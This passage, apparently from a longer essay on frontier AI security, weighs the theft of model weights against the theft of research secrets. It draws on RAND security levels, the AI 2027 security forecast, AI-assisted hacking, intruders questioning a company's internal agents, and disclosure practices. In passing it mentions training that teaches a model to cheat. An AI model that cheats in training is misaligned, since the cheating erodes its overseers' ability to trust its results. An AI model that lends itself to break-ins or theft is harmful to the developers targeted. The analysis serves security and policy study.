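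Detecting a theft is of limited help because the owner can't take the copy back. Detection shortens t only if the victim's government can then cut off the thief's access to chips, for instance by barring the thief from overseas data centres. A thief with enough chips at home could keep using the copy.

The victim's own progress affects how much the extra months matter. Suppose the victim's research goes three times as fast as the thief's, so the victim's lead grows by two months every month. If the thief steals the model and can use it equally well, the lead stops growing, but the thief is still behind. When the victim builds a model that raises its research speed to four times the thief's original speed, the lead starts growing again, by a month every month. To catch up, the thief would need to steal again or use the stolen model to build something better. The formula leaves out this second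 possibility, so it may understate the value of a model that is good at designing its successors.

The formula also suggests why the two arguments lead to different orders. At the rate of progress RAND cites, a secret that triples efficiency saves a thief about 13 months of research. Using a stolen model for six months would save as much time if r were about 3.2. The secret was worth far more in 2024, when AI barely helped with research, but the two are nearly equal at the top of Cotra's range. If everyone's research went three times as fast, the secret's 13-month advantage would last only about four months.

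The comparison is rough, because a spy with good access would probably learn more than one secret. It also assumes that the thief can use either the model or the secrets. A company with plenty of chips and a weak research team might prefer the model even at a low r.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI developers. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how well the leading American company would protect its weights and its secrets, rating both on RAND's five security levels.

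| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to the main secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Staff leaking them to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |

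To reach a given level for weights, the company must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must keep the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the month's most useful 10 kilobytes of text.

Dean expected the protection of secrets to lag behind that of weights because secrets are harder to protect. About a thousand employees could repeat important secrets from memory, and a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some. Dean puts the data rate needed to steal secrets at about a million times lower than for weights. The forecast's own figures, 1 kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, imply a rate two billion times lower, which strengthens Dean's argument.

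In the scenario, strict secrecy becomes possible once AI does most of the research. The company can then cut the number of people who know the secrets from 2,000 to 300 in four months. This is a practical objection to Aschenbrenner's order, because he wanted the strictest secrecy while companies still needed many people to make progress.

In Dean's forecast, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security. Dean gave no date for a theft of secrets, treating leaks as a constant problem. He based some of these judgements on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. In January 2025, ten respondents gave an average estimate of 51% for the chance that a group of 200 carefully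 selected top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person.

Some of the forecast for December 2026 has been accurate. Dean predicted level 3 for weights, and the recent reviews found OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. The predicted doubling of research speed is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although the AI Futures Project has since said its estimate for early 2025 was too high. The forecast was less accurate about China. Dean expected the government to start merging China's AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but Moonshot, Alibaba and others are still separate, and Moonshot still publishes model weights.

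The scenario's date for the theft has not yet arrived. Dean has the company reaching SL4 for weights by August 2027 and SL5 by December, which looks optimistic. Anthropic, for one, has not promised to reach SL4 by then. A pre-publication reviewer of the scenario also thought China would probably steal a second model. Developers were moving toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might compress the weights further than Dean assumed, so limits on outgoing data would protect them less.

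### Cheaper break-ins

Ladish argued in 2024 that the leading states could break into almost any target, but that the cost forced them to choose among targets. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars, and using it risks revealing it. A model that finds such flaws cheaply would let states attack more targets and might give smaller groups abilities previously limited to states. Three researchers have already used Claude to get into OpenAI.

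*AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is also making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. If so, a thief could use a stolen model for longer before anyone responded.

RAND assumes that a criminal gang has ten people and $1 million. Such a gang can achieve more as AI improves, so a company that leaves its defences unchanged may drop from SL3 to SL2. Dean estimates that AI could do the daily work of three top hackers in December 2026 and of 250 in August 2027. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and Dean tentatively expects defenders to have the advantage from 2028. The next year or two may therefore be the most dangerous.

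By making hacking easier, AI increases the risk to anything on a network, including weights, code and research notes. Easier hacking is much less help to a spy who wants to bribe an engineer or listen to a conversation. In this respect, AI strengthens the case for protecting weights first, because a growing share of attacks will come through the network, where the weights are stored.

#### When one theft yields both

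The distinction between weights and secrets may also be weakening, since a stolen model might, as Banerjee noted, reproduce information from its developer's internal documents. Companies don't disclose how much of their own research they train their internal models on, so outsiders can't tell how much of it a stolen model could reveal. Even a model without that training might rediscover some of the methods if it were capable enough at research.

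An intruder using the model inside the company could learn still more. OpenAI's agents write research code, fix infrastructure and monitor training runs, so they need access to many of the company's technical details. This strongly supports Greenblatt's concern about unauthorised internal use, because the intruder could question the agents without moving any large files.

Banerjee gives the example of a stolen unreleased model that makes research five times faster. By the formula above, six months of using it would be worth 24 months of ordinary progress, in addition to any secrets the thief learned from it. A thief who stole only research secrets would still have to train a model.

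### The case for openness

Many researchers would rather share methods than guard them. Niels Bohr insisted that physicists must never adopt secrecy in nuclear research. In AI, universities and small companies have built on published ideas such as the transformer. Publication also lets outsiders check methods for faults. If competitors would discover a technique within months anyway, a company gains little by keeping it secret and prevents everyone else from using it.

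The main argument against sharing is that careless developers benefit too. A cheaper way to train dangerous models would reach criminals as well as universities, and nobody could withdraw it. This objection is weaker for research on making models safe, which most people would want every developer to use. But safety research is hard to separate from research on making models more capable, because a method that makes models follow instructions better can also make them more capable.

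Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to catch faults in its own training. Anthropic's review of its practice tasks showed how easily such faults arise. If only a few people may see how a company trains its models, fewer people can notice that the training is teaching a model to cheat. Safety researchers would need exceptions to any strict limits on access, and each exception would give a spy another person to recruit.

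Protecting research secrets can keep important evidence from the public, as METR's study of Anthropic shows. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is legitimate, but the cuts prevent other experts from checking how close Anthropic is to automating its research.

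A company's public account can also be less complete than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also put its central estimate slightly below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which saw the private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

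A company could disclose how fast its research is going without revealing how it achieves that speed. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that METR's report had to be cut to be published, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Even a figure for research speed alone is of some use to a thief, who can put it into the formula above to estimate what the weights are worth.
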